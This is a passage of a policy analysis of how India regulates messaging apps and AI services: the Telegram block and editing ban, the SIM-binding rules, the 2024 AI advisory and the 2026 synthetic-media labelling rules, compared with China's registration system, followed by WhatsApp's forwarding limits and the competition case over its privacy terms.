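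The judgment is least convincing on alternatives. The committee had asserted that nobody could separate lawful from unlawful messages on Telegram in real time. Telegram replied that it had the technical ability to detect unlawful content, and Karia did not resolve the disagreement. He also did not consider any measure between deleting individual channels and blocking Telegram nationwide, such as a one-week freeze on new public channels. Such a measure might not have worked in the five days left before the exam, but Karia made no finding on that. An end date limits how long the block lasts, but it does not reduce the effect on 150 million people in the meantime.

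Karia also accepted the brief reasons given at the outset, holding that an emergency order needs no more because the company gets a hearing afterwards. Telegram had argued that there was no emergency because it had been talking to officials for weeks. The committee answered that the threat had grown as the exam approached, even though the government had sought corrective measures at least 35 times since October 2024.

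### The order to disable message editing

The editing ban bears more directly on product launches, because with it the government told a company how its product should work.

The ban was a response to a trick for faking exam leaks. A fraudster posts a file in a channel before the exam, then edits the message afterward to replace the file with the genuine paper. Telegram keeps the message's original time, so the channel appears to have had the paper in advance, and he can show this to the next victims as proof. The ban was to outlast the block by eight days because the trick works only after the exam.

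MeitY put the ban on editing messages in the same order as the block and cited only Section 69A as its authority. That section lets the government direct a company to "block for access by the public" any information. Turning off editing doesn't obviously do that, because people can still read every message and lose only the ability to change one.

The ministry could use the court's reasoning to argue that the code behind the edit button is also information, so disabling the button blocks public access to it. The judgment does not record anyone making this argument. Karia decided that the government had the power to block Telegram, then weighed the block and the editing ban together for proportionality. Telegram had challenged the block, but not the editing ban, as beyond Section 69A, and had challenged the editing ban as disproportionate. Indian courts do not generally treat a judgment as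 binding on a point that nobody argued, so the case is poor authority for ordering a company to remove a feature, although MeitY did issue such an order and the court left it in place.

It is unclear whether Telegram ever switched editing off. The company told the court that it had complied with the order, but the only example it gave was the 900 links.

On 16 June Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote on X that the company was making the "edited" label more visible to prevent backdating scams. The committee treated the post as an admission that the existing label was inadequate and that the design was deliberate. Companies that read this judgment may hesitate to announce a fix while a regulator is still deciding what to do.

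### The SIM rule

The telecom department's order affects product design more and has no end date. *DOT's directions for SIM binding* (2025), from the Ministry of Communications, announced directions that the department had sent on 28 November 2025 to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Snapchat, Arattai, ShareChat, Josh and JioChat.

Messaging apps usually check a phone number only when someone registers, so scammers abroad can run accounts with Indian numbers without having the SIM card. Web versions create a similar gap because a user can link a browser to the account by scanning a QR code, and the session can then continue for a long time, far from the phone.

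The directions dealt with each gap separately.

- The app must stay linked to the SIM card for the registered number, and must not work unless that card is active and in the phone.
- The web version must log users out at least every six hours, after which they can link it again with a QR code.

Companies had 90 days to make the changes and 120 days to report on them. The department pointed out that Indian banking and payment apps already tie accounts to a device in this way.

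The SIM rule's legal basis is the Telecom Cyber Security Rules of 2024, made under the Telecommunications Act of 2023. As the lawyers Gupta and Gupta explain in *India's SIM-binding mandate*, the directions apply to a category of business that uses phone numbers to identify its customers. A company can fall into this category without running a network or holding a telecom licence. An AI assistant that signs people up by Indian mobile number might too, although the directions name only communication apps.

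#### From 90 days to thirteen months

The government at first refused to soften the rule. On 26 February 2026, the day the 90 days ran out, communications minister Jyotiraditya Scindia said there were no plans to relax the six-hour logout, according to ThePrint. Asked about the industry's resistance, he said there could be no compromise on national security.

Five weeks later the government compromised. On 2 April a junior minister told the upper house of Parliament that companies had until 31 December 2026 to comply, as PTI's *SIM Binding Compliance Deadline* reported. He also said that companies should use risk analysis to decide when to end web sessions, and that the government had set no time limit. The trade-press report *DoT extends deadline for OTT app SIM binding to December 31, 2026* attributed the change to industry resistance. Companies had said they could not be ready on both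 Android and Apple phones before October or November.

It is unclear whether the government has dropped the six-hour logout. Kumar's newspaper report *Govt to enforce SIM binding for WhatsApp, Telegram from Jan 1* (2026) still lists it among the requirements, and quotes a telecom official who said in October that "we are all set" to start on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (2026) also reports that the government's statements on this point differ. The written answer to Parliament is probably the better guide, since Kumar may have repeated the original directions.

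Kumar also reported that Snapchat was exempt and that Signal had not answered the government's notices. In September, Apple released an iPhone patch that detects a missing SIM card, so the order has already affected a product made by a company it does not name.

The main requirement remains in place, but no company has yet had to comply with it. On 4 December, Deccan Chronicle's *SIM Binding From January 1* (2026) still gave 31 December as the deadline. WhatsApp had privately resisted the rule, according to Reuters' *WhatsApp resists India's SIM card rule for messaging apps* (2026). It proposed applying the rule only to high-risk users, but the government refused, according to Kanchwala's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (2026).

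#### Objections to the rule

The Broadband India Forum, which is an industry body, the consumer group CUTS International and the India SME Forum made much the same proposal as WhatsApp, according to Hindustan Times' *Limit SIM-binding to risky accounts, groups write to Department of Telecommunications* (2026). They claimed in their letter that they were "not seeking any relaxation", which is hard to reconcile with asking the department to exempt most users. A new fraud account can also look ordinary until someone complains, so a rule for risky accounts might take effect only after the first victims had lost their money.

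The complaint about disruption is more persuasive. The Internet and Mobile Association of India warned that forced logouts would interrupt businesses that answer customers through web messaging, according to EconoTimes. CUTS's *SIM binding mandate may cause operational disruptions for 80% of consumers* also predicted disruptions for 60% of small businesses. That forecast predates the softening of the six-hour logout rule, so it probably overstates the effect of the current version. The SIM requirement would still affect travellers who replace their Indian card with a local one, and anyone who uses an account on a device without a SIM slot.

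The SIM rule may also catch fewer criminals than the department hopes. The directions do not affect a phone roaming abroad with its Indian SIM inside, so a gang could carry Indian cards to another country and keep one in each phone. That would cost more than the present method. Police could look up each card's registered owner, but that person may have sold the card or never known it existed. CUTS recommended stricter identity checks for SIM purchases, which would address this problem directly.

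The legal objection is that the department has stretched a telecoms law to cover how apps work. Gupta and Gupta found no comparable country that requires messaging apps to check continuously for a SIM. That makes the rule unusual but not necessarily unlawful, and no court seems to have tested it.

### X's challenge to takedown notices

In 2025, the social network X tried to limit a different government power, under Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. A platform loses safe harbour under that section if the government notifies it that someone is using material on its service to break the law and the platform doesn't remove the material quickly. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, a portal run by the home ministry's cybercrime centre.

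X argued that Section 79(3)(b) had become a second blocking power without the protections of Section 69A, which has a fixed list of grounds and a review committee. A much wider range of officials can issue notices under Section 79(3)(b), and a platform that ignores one risks liability for the content. X relied on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the 2015 judgment in which the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A, partly because of its safeguards, and read Section 79(3)(b) narrowly.

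The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that the 2015 judgment concerned older rules and did not govern the current ones. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the free-speech right that India's constitution gives to citizens. X appealed to a two-judge bench of the same court, so the ruling may be overturned. A month after the ruling, the government amended the rules so that only fairly senior officials could send such notices, which addressed part of X's complaint.

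Telegram is also a foreign company, registered in Dubai, but Karia did not raise that obstacle nine months later. He weighed the block against the interests of Telegram's Indian users. Foreign companies therefore cannot be sure which arguments an Indian court will let them make.

### Power over product design

The Karnataka ruling does little to help MeitY act against product features. Section 79(3)(b) covers the removal of unlawful material, but a username system or an AI assistant is a tool that people might use to produce such material. An official would need a different legal power to stop a launch.

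The Delhi ruling helps MeitY more, but mainly as a threat. The ministry might argue that if it can block a whole app, it can also take the milder step of disabling one part. Courts could reject this, because the Act lets the ministry block access but not redesign products. The argument is weaker still for a feature that hasn't launched, since the public has no access to block. Still, a company would rather lose a feature than its whole service, and anyone who ignores a Section 69A order risks up to seven years in prison. Telegram was blocked despite having 150 million Indian users, although a block on WhatsApp would affect more than three times as many people.

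The telecom rules come closest to giving the government power over app design. The department used them to tell companies how their apps must behave, for every Indian user and indefinitely, without showing any threat to public order. So far, enforcement has been weak. If WhatsApp has not complied by 31 December, the department will have to extend the deadline again or penalise the company, and a penalty could lead to the first court ruling on whether telecom law allows such orders.

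## India's attempt to require permission for AI models, and the rules that followed

On 1 March 2024, two years before it stopped WhatsApp's usernames, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI to users in India. It dropped the demand two weeks later, and the AI rules India has since enacted do not require approval.

### Gemini's answer about Modi

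The dispute began when Gemini, Google's chatbot, answered the question "Is Modi a fascist?" The Wire's *Modi Govt Now Says AI Advisory Only Advisory, Not Regulatory Framework* (2024) described the answer as certain. Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* quoted a more guarded reply that mentioned accusations against the prime minister and the views of some experts. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, accused Google of directly violating India's intermediary rules and criminal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. The government issued the advisory days later.

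MeitY probably had reasons for the new advisory besides anger at Gemini. It had already sent platforms an advisory in December 2023, when it was worried about deepfakes, and it described the new one as a continuation. A general election was also seven weeks away, and in one clause MeitY told platforms that their AI must not threaten the integrity of the electoral process.

During those two weeks, on 12 March, Google announced in a blog post about the Indian election that it had begun limiting the election questions Gemini would answer. It had announced similar limits in December 2023 for elections elsewhere, so the row with Chandrasekhar was at most part of the reason.

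### The permission clause

MeitY's advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), applied to "all intermediaries / platforms". It did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Every large language model makes mistakes, so an official could have called any of them unreliable. MeitY set no criteria for granting permission, so a company that wanted to comply would not have known what to send. It also set no time limit for deciding and no way to appeal.

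Within three days, ministers started describing the advisory more narrowly than it was written. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said instead that platforms in healthcare and agriculture were exempt and that the advisory would apply to social media. Neither exemption appears in the advisory. Vaishnaw also described it as advice to "test your model before launching", a much milder request than getting the government's permission first.

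Chandrasekhar defended the permission process as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. But nothing in the Information Technology Act makes government permission a defence against a consumer's claim.

Critics objected to the policy and its legal basis. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the policy a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). The Wire asked which rule or law the ministry was relying on. The advisory cited the 2021 IT Rules, which give MeitY no power to approve software. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also pointed out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

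### What the replacement kept

MeitY issued a new advisory on 15 March, one day before platforms' first compliance reports were due. *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, a summary by the legal-technology company Lexplosion, allows a clause-by-clause comparison of the original and revised advisories.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
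| Under-tested or unreliable AI | Explicit government permission, plus a label warning that output may be wrong | Label only |
| Consent pop-up telling users about errors | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent mechanism |
| Unlawful content | Platforms must not let users create or share it with AI | Same |
| Bias and elections | AI must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Same |
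| Terms of service | Must warn users about the consequences of unlawful content | Same |
| Possible deepfakes or misinformation | Label or permanent identifier that can be traced to the tool, its user and the first creator | Same |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Warning of prosecution | Yes | Yes |

The ministry dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept some demands that were arguably harder to meet. One was that a language model permit no bias at all, which no developer can guarantee. The warning of prosecution also stayed. The replacement therefore did little to reassure cautious legal departments, although it removed the only clause that could have delayed a launch.

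Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, attributed the retreat to public debate, while the Indian law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, pointed to ambiguities in the text. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the reversal as a sign of an agile government. That is generous, because the ministry would probably have heard these objections in private if it had consulted anyone beforehand.

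Another likely reason is that different companies stood to lose from the two measures. The permission clause, read literally, covered Indian start-ups, which the government wanted to encourage. Chandrasekhar's first correction was to exempt them. The username notice named one foreign company, which had no domestic industry to complain on its behalf.

### Labels on AI-generated media

India then turned to formal rules. MeitY published a draft in October 2025, finalised the rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. They amend the 2021 IT Rules, so the penalty for not complying is loss of safe harbour.

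The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it seems real and appears to show a real person or event. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) lists the exceptions: routine editing such as colour correction, good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials, and translation and accessibility tools that do not change the substance.

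Intermediaries that offer tools for making such media have the most to do.

- They must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, false documents, content about obtaining weapons or explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events.
- They must label everything else clearly. Images and video need a visible label, and audio needs a spoken disclosure at the start.
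- They must embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool, where this is technically feasible, and must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

Large social media platforms, for which the threshold is 5 million registered users in India, have further duties. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes the wider package. Before a post goes live, the platform must ask the user whether AI made it, take proportionate technical steps to check the answer, and label the post if AI made it. A platform that knowingly permits or promotes unlabelled material is treated as having failed its due diligence. That clause is nearly unchanged from the October draft, MeitY (2025).

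The main concession to companies was dropping the minimum label size. The draft rules would have required a label covering at least 10% of an image's surface, or a disclaimer lasting for the first 10% of an audio clip, according to the law firm Freshfields. The final rules require only that labels be prominent. *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co published on Mondaq, notes that a fixed size might not have suited every kind of content. Companies can put a modest label on pictures worldwide, but a banner over a tenth of every picture would have pushed them to build a separate Indian version of their products.

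The final rules also leave out text, although the 2024 advisories had asked for labels on synthetic text as well as on images and sound. Gemini's answer about Modi, which prompted the advisories, would not need a label under the final rules.

MeitY seems to have drafted the rules somewhat hastily. Its *Corrigenda* (2026), a gazette notice published six days after the rules took effect, corrected a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure instead of its penal code.

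It is hard to tell how much the rules changed products, because the largest companies had begun labelling AI media worldwide before India required it. YouTube has asked uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made footage since March 2024. The same year, Meta started labelling AI images on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI began attaching provenance metadata to the images its tools produce. The Indian rules go further by requiring platforms to check what users declare, which depends on detection software that makes mistakes. Metadata is also easy to lose, since a screenshot does not carry it.

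By April 2026 the government considered compliance unsatisfactory, according to *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026), from Vision IAS, a news digest for civil-service candidates. On 21 April MeitY proposed that the label stay visible throughout a video. A disclosure in the opening seconds would no longer be enough, ThePrint explained. Companies could have predicted this when the ministry dropped the 10% figure, because a vague standard leaves the regulator free to decide later that a label is too small or too brief.

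### Two hours and three hours

The February amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful material after a court or the government notifies them. They have two hours, down from 24, to remove content after a complaint about nudity, sexual imagery or impersonation, including morphed images, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026).

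The two-hour limit is well justified, because a sexual deepfake can spread widely in a day. The three-hour limit is harder to defend, because it covers everything from defamation to contempt of court and leaves platforms little time to consider whether a notice is right. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) argued that short deadlines prevent platforms from weighing context and encourage them to remove lawful speech. It also cited a March newspaper report that the government was considering a one-hour limit.

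Officials do not always describe the new system consistently. In Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), one said in November that deepfake victims usually need a police complaint or court order to get the material removed, and that the government might let them go directly to platforms. The February amendments already seem to allow this. Perhaps platforms have been insisting on a complaint or order anyway, in which case the two-hour rule has not been working as intended.

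None of these deadlines delays a product launch. A company can release an image generator in India on the same day as elsewhere if its labels work and it has enough staff to handle complaints at night.

### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

All these duties fall on intermediaries, and it is not clear that an AI company is one. The Act's definition covers services that handle records on behalf of another person, as WhatsApp clearly does. It may not cover a chatbot, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's model and not from another user.

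The government has declined to settle the question. On 29 July 2026 it told Parliament that the answer depends on the service's nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That is probably sound law, since one app may both host users' images and write its own text.

MeitY's bargaining power over a chatbot's launch depends on whether the chatbot counts as an intermediary. If it does, the ministry can threaten the company with losing safe harbour, as it did when it wrote to X in January 2026 about the chatbot Grok. If it does not, the company has no safe harbour to lose and would be answerable for its model's output under ordinary law. That liability might worry the company more, but courts would enforce it, and the ministry could not use it to negotiate over a launch.

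### The draft that would make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published a second set of draft amendments, including Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with any written "clarification, advisory, order, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline" from the ministry about their duties under the IT Rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence under Section 79. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) says the purpose is to strengthen compliance with such documents.

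The draft would, in effect, make advisories binding. An advisory letter does not currently count as a "prescribed" guideline under Section 79, but Rule 3(4) would require platforms to obey such letters.

The draft requires each document to state its legal basis, its scope and what it requires, and to be consistent with the Act and the rules. SFLC.in warned that advisories like the one on AI models would become binding if MeitY issued them after the rule took effect. That looks right for most of the 2024 advisory. The permission clause might have failed the draft's conditions, because MeitY could not have named a provision that allowed it to license AI. But the rule would have shifted the legal risk from the ministry to the company, which would have had to persuade a court of this and would have risked its safe harbour by launching before it won.

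SFLC.in also argued that the draft exceeds the Act. The Act requires the government to lay rules before Parliament, but Rule 3(4) would let officials add duties without doing so. This is the strongest legal objection, and Indian courts have previously struck down IT Rules for exceeding the Act. Amnesty objected that the draft does not require the ministry to publish its directions, so users might never learn why a platform had removed a post or held back a feature. The *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, disputed the ministry's description of the changes as "clarificatory and procedural".

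Amnesty wanted the whole draft withdrawn, and most of its submission concerned speech. The draft would extend the government's oversight of online news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. A committee of officials that now hears complaints could take up matters a ministry referred to it even if no one had complained, as ThePrint also reported. Another clause would make platforms keep user data for longer than 180 days if another law required it. These clauses have little to do with product launches, but they help explain the broad opposition.

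The consultation closed on 7 May after two extensions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026). In August an official said the ministry might bring Rule 3(4) into force separately from the rest, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported. It doesn't seem to have done so. In early December MeitY was still issuing advisories, this time calling on platforms to show users the government notices that had led to the removal of their posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). That advisory would help users, so a rule requiring platforms to follow the ministry's advisories would sometimes be beneficial.

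The government is also considering a change to the Act itself. Business Standard reported early talks about withdrawing safe harbour from platforms whose algorithms rank or promote content. Peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with messages would keep their protection, so WhatsApp's private chats would probably be unaffected. An amendment would need Parliament's approval, and officials said it would take some time.

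### Registration in China

China has the kind of approval system that MeitY's advisory suggested but did not set up. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats registration as a condition of public launch.

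Chinese developers know roughly what they have to prove. Under a technical document of February 2024, they must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their model must decline at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so domestic companies can complete the process. India's advisory had no test, no list of approved models and no office to process applications.

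Foreign companies have found it much harder. Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for iPhones and other devices, in the United States in October 2024. It needed a local partner for China, and in February 2025 the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, confirmed that the two companies would work together. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the regulator was holding up their application, and linked the delay to the trade conflict with Washington. The features had still not launched in mainland China at the end of 2025, more than a year after their US release.

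Apple dealt with this by geofencing Apple Intelligence. The features did not work on iPhones bought in mainland China, even when used abroad. iPhones bought elsewhere lost the features only when the phone was in mainland China and the owner's Apple account was also registered there. Apple released the product on its own schedule in the rest of the world.

An advisory leaves the release date to the company, and its force depends on how much the company fears the ministry. MeitY's 2024 advisory failed partly because so many firms had reason to object. The username notice worked because one firm chose to wait. An enacted rule, such as the labelling requirement, changes what companies build, but they can plan for it and don't need consent to launch. Only a licence lets the regulator hold a product back by doing nothing. China can make licensing work because the statute is explicit, the state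 can cut off services that ignore it, and Chinese users have domestic chatbots.

India could create a licence only through Parliament, and the government has shown little interest in one. MeitY's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now. A licence might also do little for safety. Much of China's testing checks whether answers are politically acceptable, and a chatbot's answer about the prime minister prompted India's advisory.

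## WhatsApp forwarding limits and privacy terms in India

Before the username dispute, India had twice pressed WhatsApp to change a feature or policy it applied worldwide, though neither case involved AI. In July 2018 MeitY complained about rumours spreading through forwarded messages. WhatsApp limited forwarding in India within three weeks and extended the limit to the rest of the world six months later. In January 2021 Indian authorities objected to WhatsApp's new privacy terms, and that dispute was before the Supreme Court five years later.

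### The killings of 2018 and the five-chat limit

In 2018 mobs in India killed people after false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on WhatsApp. DeshGujarat's *Govt of India warns WhatsApp for abuse of platform* (2018) lists killings in Assam, Maharashtra, Karnataka, Tripura and West Bengal. The Quint reported at least 19 deaths since May linked to such rumours. On 3 July MeitY told WhatsApp to use technology to contain the messages, and said the company could not evade its responsibility.

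WhatsApp replied that it was horrified by the violence, according to a copy of the letter obtained by Gadgets 360, and began labelling forwarded messages. The ministry wanted further action after a mob in Bidar killed Mohammed Azam, a 32-year-old software engineer. It issued a second notice on 19 July, according to a written answer to the Parliament of India. The ministry warned that platforms that remained "mute spectators" could face legal action as abettors, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site.

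WhatsApp announced a forwarding limit the same day. Users had been able to forward a message to more than 250 people or groups at once, according to Recode's *WhatsApp Will Drastically Limit Forwarding to Stop the Spread of Fake news* (2018). The company began testing a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where it also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. WhatsApp is very unlikely to have designed a worldwide test within hours of the second notice, so the first notice and the publicity about the killings probably mattered more.

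MeitY does not seem to have asked for a cap on forwarding. A ministerial answer posted on the website of Sanjay Singh, an Indian MP, shows that the ministry wanted measures beyond labels that would bring accountability and help the police. In practice that meant finding out who had started a rumour, which WhatsApp's encryption makes difficult and which the company later went to court to resist. WhatsApp instead gave the ministry a cap, which it could build without changing the encryption.

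WhatsApp extended its five-chat forwarding limit worldwide on 21 January 2019. *More changes to forwarding* (2018), a company blog post updated that day, says that six months of testing had significantly reduced forwarding around the world and that the limit would keep the app focused on private messaging with close contacts. The post does not mention the killings or the Indian government, and it singles out India only as the country where people forward the most. The German broadcaster DW nonetheless described the new limit as an expansion of the Indian measure, which is fair because WhatsApp had tried a five-chat limit only in India.

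WhatsApp tightened the rule again on 7 April 2020. Messages already forwarded many times, which the app marks with double arrows, could now be forwarded to only one chat at a time. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) gives the pandemic as the reason, so India had little to do with this step.

### What the limits achieved

The only before-and-after figures come from WhatsApp. The company said in 2020 that its first limits had cut total forwards by 25% worldwide. Soon after the one-chat rule took effect, a spokesperson said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to Gadgets 360, which noted that fewer forwards do not necessarily mean less misinformation. The rule itself also explains part of the second drop. If people who used to send such a message to five chats now send it to one, the count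 falls by 80% even if they are no more careful about what they forward.

The main outside test of the five-chat limit is a simulation by de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They built it from data on public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics. They joined the groups through invitation links and collected messages from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it.

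| Country | Groups | Users | Distinct images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 |
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 |

The researchers tracked images because people usually forward them unaltered, which makes copies easy to recognise. They built a network for each country, linking any two groups that shared a member.

They ran a model from epidemiology on these networks. Every user starts as susceptible. One user, chosen at random, posts a message to some groups, and everyone in those groups becomes exposed. Each exposed user then has some chance of passing the message on, and the model counts users who do so as infected. The forwarding limit caps how many groups an infected user can send the message to. They compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 and varied the chance of sharing from 0.1% to 100%.

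Lower limits slowed the spread but did not stop it. The paper is inconsistent about how much, giving a factor of about ten in the results section and, in the conclusion, up to a hundred for a limit of five compared with 256. A highly viral message still reached nearly the whole network. With the limit at five, a message that circulated for 100 simulation rounds could expose more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually infected almost everyone.

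The researchers converted rounds to minutes using the observed gaps between successive posts of the same image. In one such run for India, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with a forwarding limit of five. The message took about two days to reach half of users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. It spread quickly in India partly because of automated, spam-like posting in the groups the researchers joined, so the result probably overstates how fast a rumour moves between ordinary people.

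The model overstates the limit's effect in one respect, because it assumes a user can never send the message to more than five groups. The real app limits only each act of forwarding, so a user can forward the same message again. However, the sample consists of public political groups, where strangers link distant parts of the network, so a rumour in family and village groups would probably spread more slowly than in the simulation. The study did not compare real forwarding before and after the limit was introduced.

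A tenfold delay could still help with the problem that alarmed MeitY, because police or a fact-checker may need only a few hours to deny a rumour about kidnappers. De Freitas Melo and colleagues also saw a chance to intervene early in a message's spread, and suggested that WhatsApp temporarily restrict forwarding by suspect users, especially during elections.

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) used data that Indian users donated from their own groups, and it still described the effect of the limits as an open question. It found that harmful messages spread mainly as videos and images. None of this work measures whether the limits prevented any killings, which would be hard to do because the police were also making arrests and warning the public.

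### The privacy terms of 2021

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms of service and a new privacy policy, to take effect on 8 February. It sent users a notice listing the changes, including changes to how it worked with Facebook, its parent company, now called Meta. After 8 February, WhatsApp told them, "you will need to accept these updates to continue using WhatsApp". The Competition Commission of India's *Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy for WhatsApp users* (2024) reproduces the notice.

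WhatsApp had made a similar change to its terms in August 2016, but that time it gave existing users 30 days to opt out of sharing their account information with Facebook for advertising. The Delhi High Court upheld the 2016 update, reasoning that anyone who disliked it could delete the app, and the Competition Commission dismissed a complaint about it in 2017. In 2021 WhatsApp said it would still honour the old opt-outs, which helped only the people who had opted out during those 30 days.

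MeitY wrote to WhatsApp's chief executive, Will Cathcart, on 18 January 2021, asking him to withdraw the changes and objecting that Europeans were getting better terms than Indians. In May it repeated the demand and gave the company seven days to answer. These letters had the same weakness as the username notice of 2026, since India had no data-protection statute at the time and no provision let the ministry veto a company's terms.

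WhatsApp never withdrew the policy, but it backed away from the ultimatum. On 15 January it moved the deadline to 15 May. This was three days before MeitY's first letter, so the delay was probably a response to the public backlash. On 7 May it promised that nobody in India would lose their account or any functions for refusing, at least until a data-protection law came into effect. Later that month it told reporters it had no plans to limit the app for users in any country who had not accepted.

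After the promise, users no longer faced losing the app, but WhatsApp still asked them to accept the terms. About 264.5 million Indian users had accepted by May 2021, many of them while they still believed they would lose the app if they refused. By March 2023 the total was 594.5 million. The ministry's letters, at most, helped to remove a penalty for refusing, and most people accepted anyway.

### The competition case

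The Competition Commission had a firmer legal footing than MeitY. Indian competition law bars dominant companies from imposing unfair conditions on customers, and the Commission can investigate on its own initiative. It ordered an inquiry on 24 March 2021.

WhatsApp and Facebook tried to stop the inquiry by arguing that it concerned privacy, an issue already before other courts. A Delhi judge rejected the argument in April 2021, a larger bench did the same in August 2022, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene that October. In its final order, the Commission answered that data determines how strongly digital companies compete, so the terms on which a dominant company collects it are a competition matter. A legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer describes the decision as the Commission's first attempt to resolve the overlap between privacy and competition law.

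The order came on 18 November 2024, nearly four years after the update. The Commission found that the take-it-or-leave-it terms were unfair and that sharing WhatsApp data with Meta's other businesses kept rivals out of online display advertising. It fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, and Meta said it would appeal, as JURIST's *Meta to appeal India penalty on WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024) reported. It also ordered changes to the product:

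- WhatsApp could not share user data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years.
- For other purposes unrelated to running WhatsApp, it could not make sharing a condition of using the app, and had to offer Indian users an opt-out by in-app notice and in the settings.
- The policy had to explain which data went where and why.

The fine was small for Meta, equal to a little over four days of 2022 Indian revenue from WhatsApp and Meta's display advertising. The Commission set the penalty at 4% of the two businesses' average annual Indian revenue from 2020 to 2022, which was 133 billion rupees, and then cut it by 60%. One reason for the cut was WhatsApp's promise of 7 May 2021, which was a partial retreat.

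Meta argued that the calculation should use only WhatsApp's revenue, which was less than 2% of the combined revenue. The same method would then have produced a fine of about 35 million rupees, or roughly $400,000.

The five-year ban was the most expensive part of the order, but the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals from the Commission, suspended it while the case continued. The tribunal noted that WhatsApp is free and that the ban might cause its business model to collapse, according to an updated version of Storyboard18's *CCI slaps Rs 213 crore fine on Meta over WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024).

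On 4 November 2025 the tribunal struck out the ban and upheld the fine and the other directions. *Meta Platforms Inc vs Competition Commission Of India* (Bhushan, 2025) held that the Commission had not explained why the ban should last five years, and that a ban became unnecessary once users could choose for themselves. The second reason is doubtful if most users never open the settings. An opt-out leaves sharing on for everyone who ignores the notice, so Meta could keep much of the advantage over rivals that the Commission had objected to.

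The tribunal also treated the two companies inconsistently. It rejected a finding that Meta had used its strength in messaging to protect its advertising business, because WhatsApp and Meta are separate legal entities. It then approved a fine based on their joint revenue, because Meta controls WhatsApp.

In December 2025 the tribunal clarified that users' choice must also cover advertising data and that consent should be express and revocable. It gave the companies three months to comply, according to *Meta, WhatsApp to Comply with Data Consent Rules by March 16* (2026). Express consent sounds like an opt-in, but the Commission's direction, which the tribunal had upheld, requires only an opt-out. That difference could affect Meta's revenue more than the fine does.

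Meta and WhatsApp challenged the ruling in the Supreme Court, and the Commission asked the court to restore the five-year ban, according to Lokmat Times. Verdictum's *Meta And WhatsApp Undertake Before Supreme Court To Comply With Data Privacy* (2026) reported that the judges described the data sharing as a "decent way of committing theft" at a hearing on 3 February 2026. They threatened to dismiss the companies' appeal unless the companies undertook not to share user data, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*.

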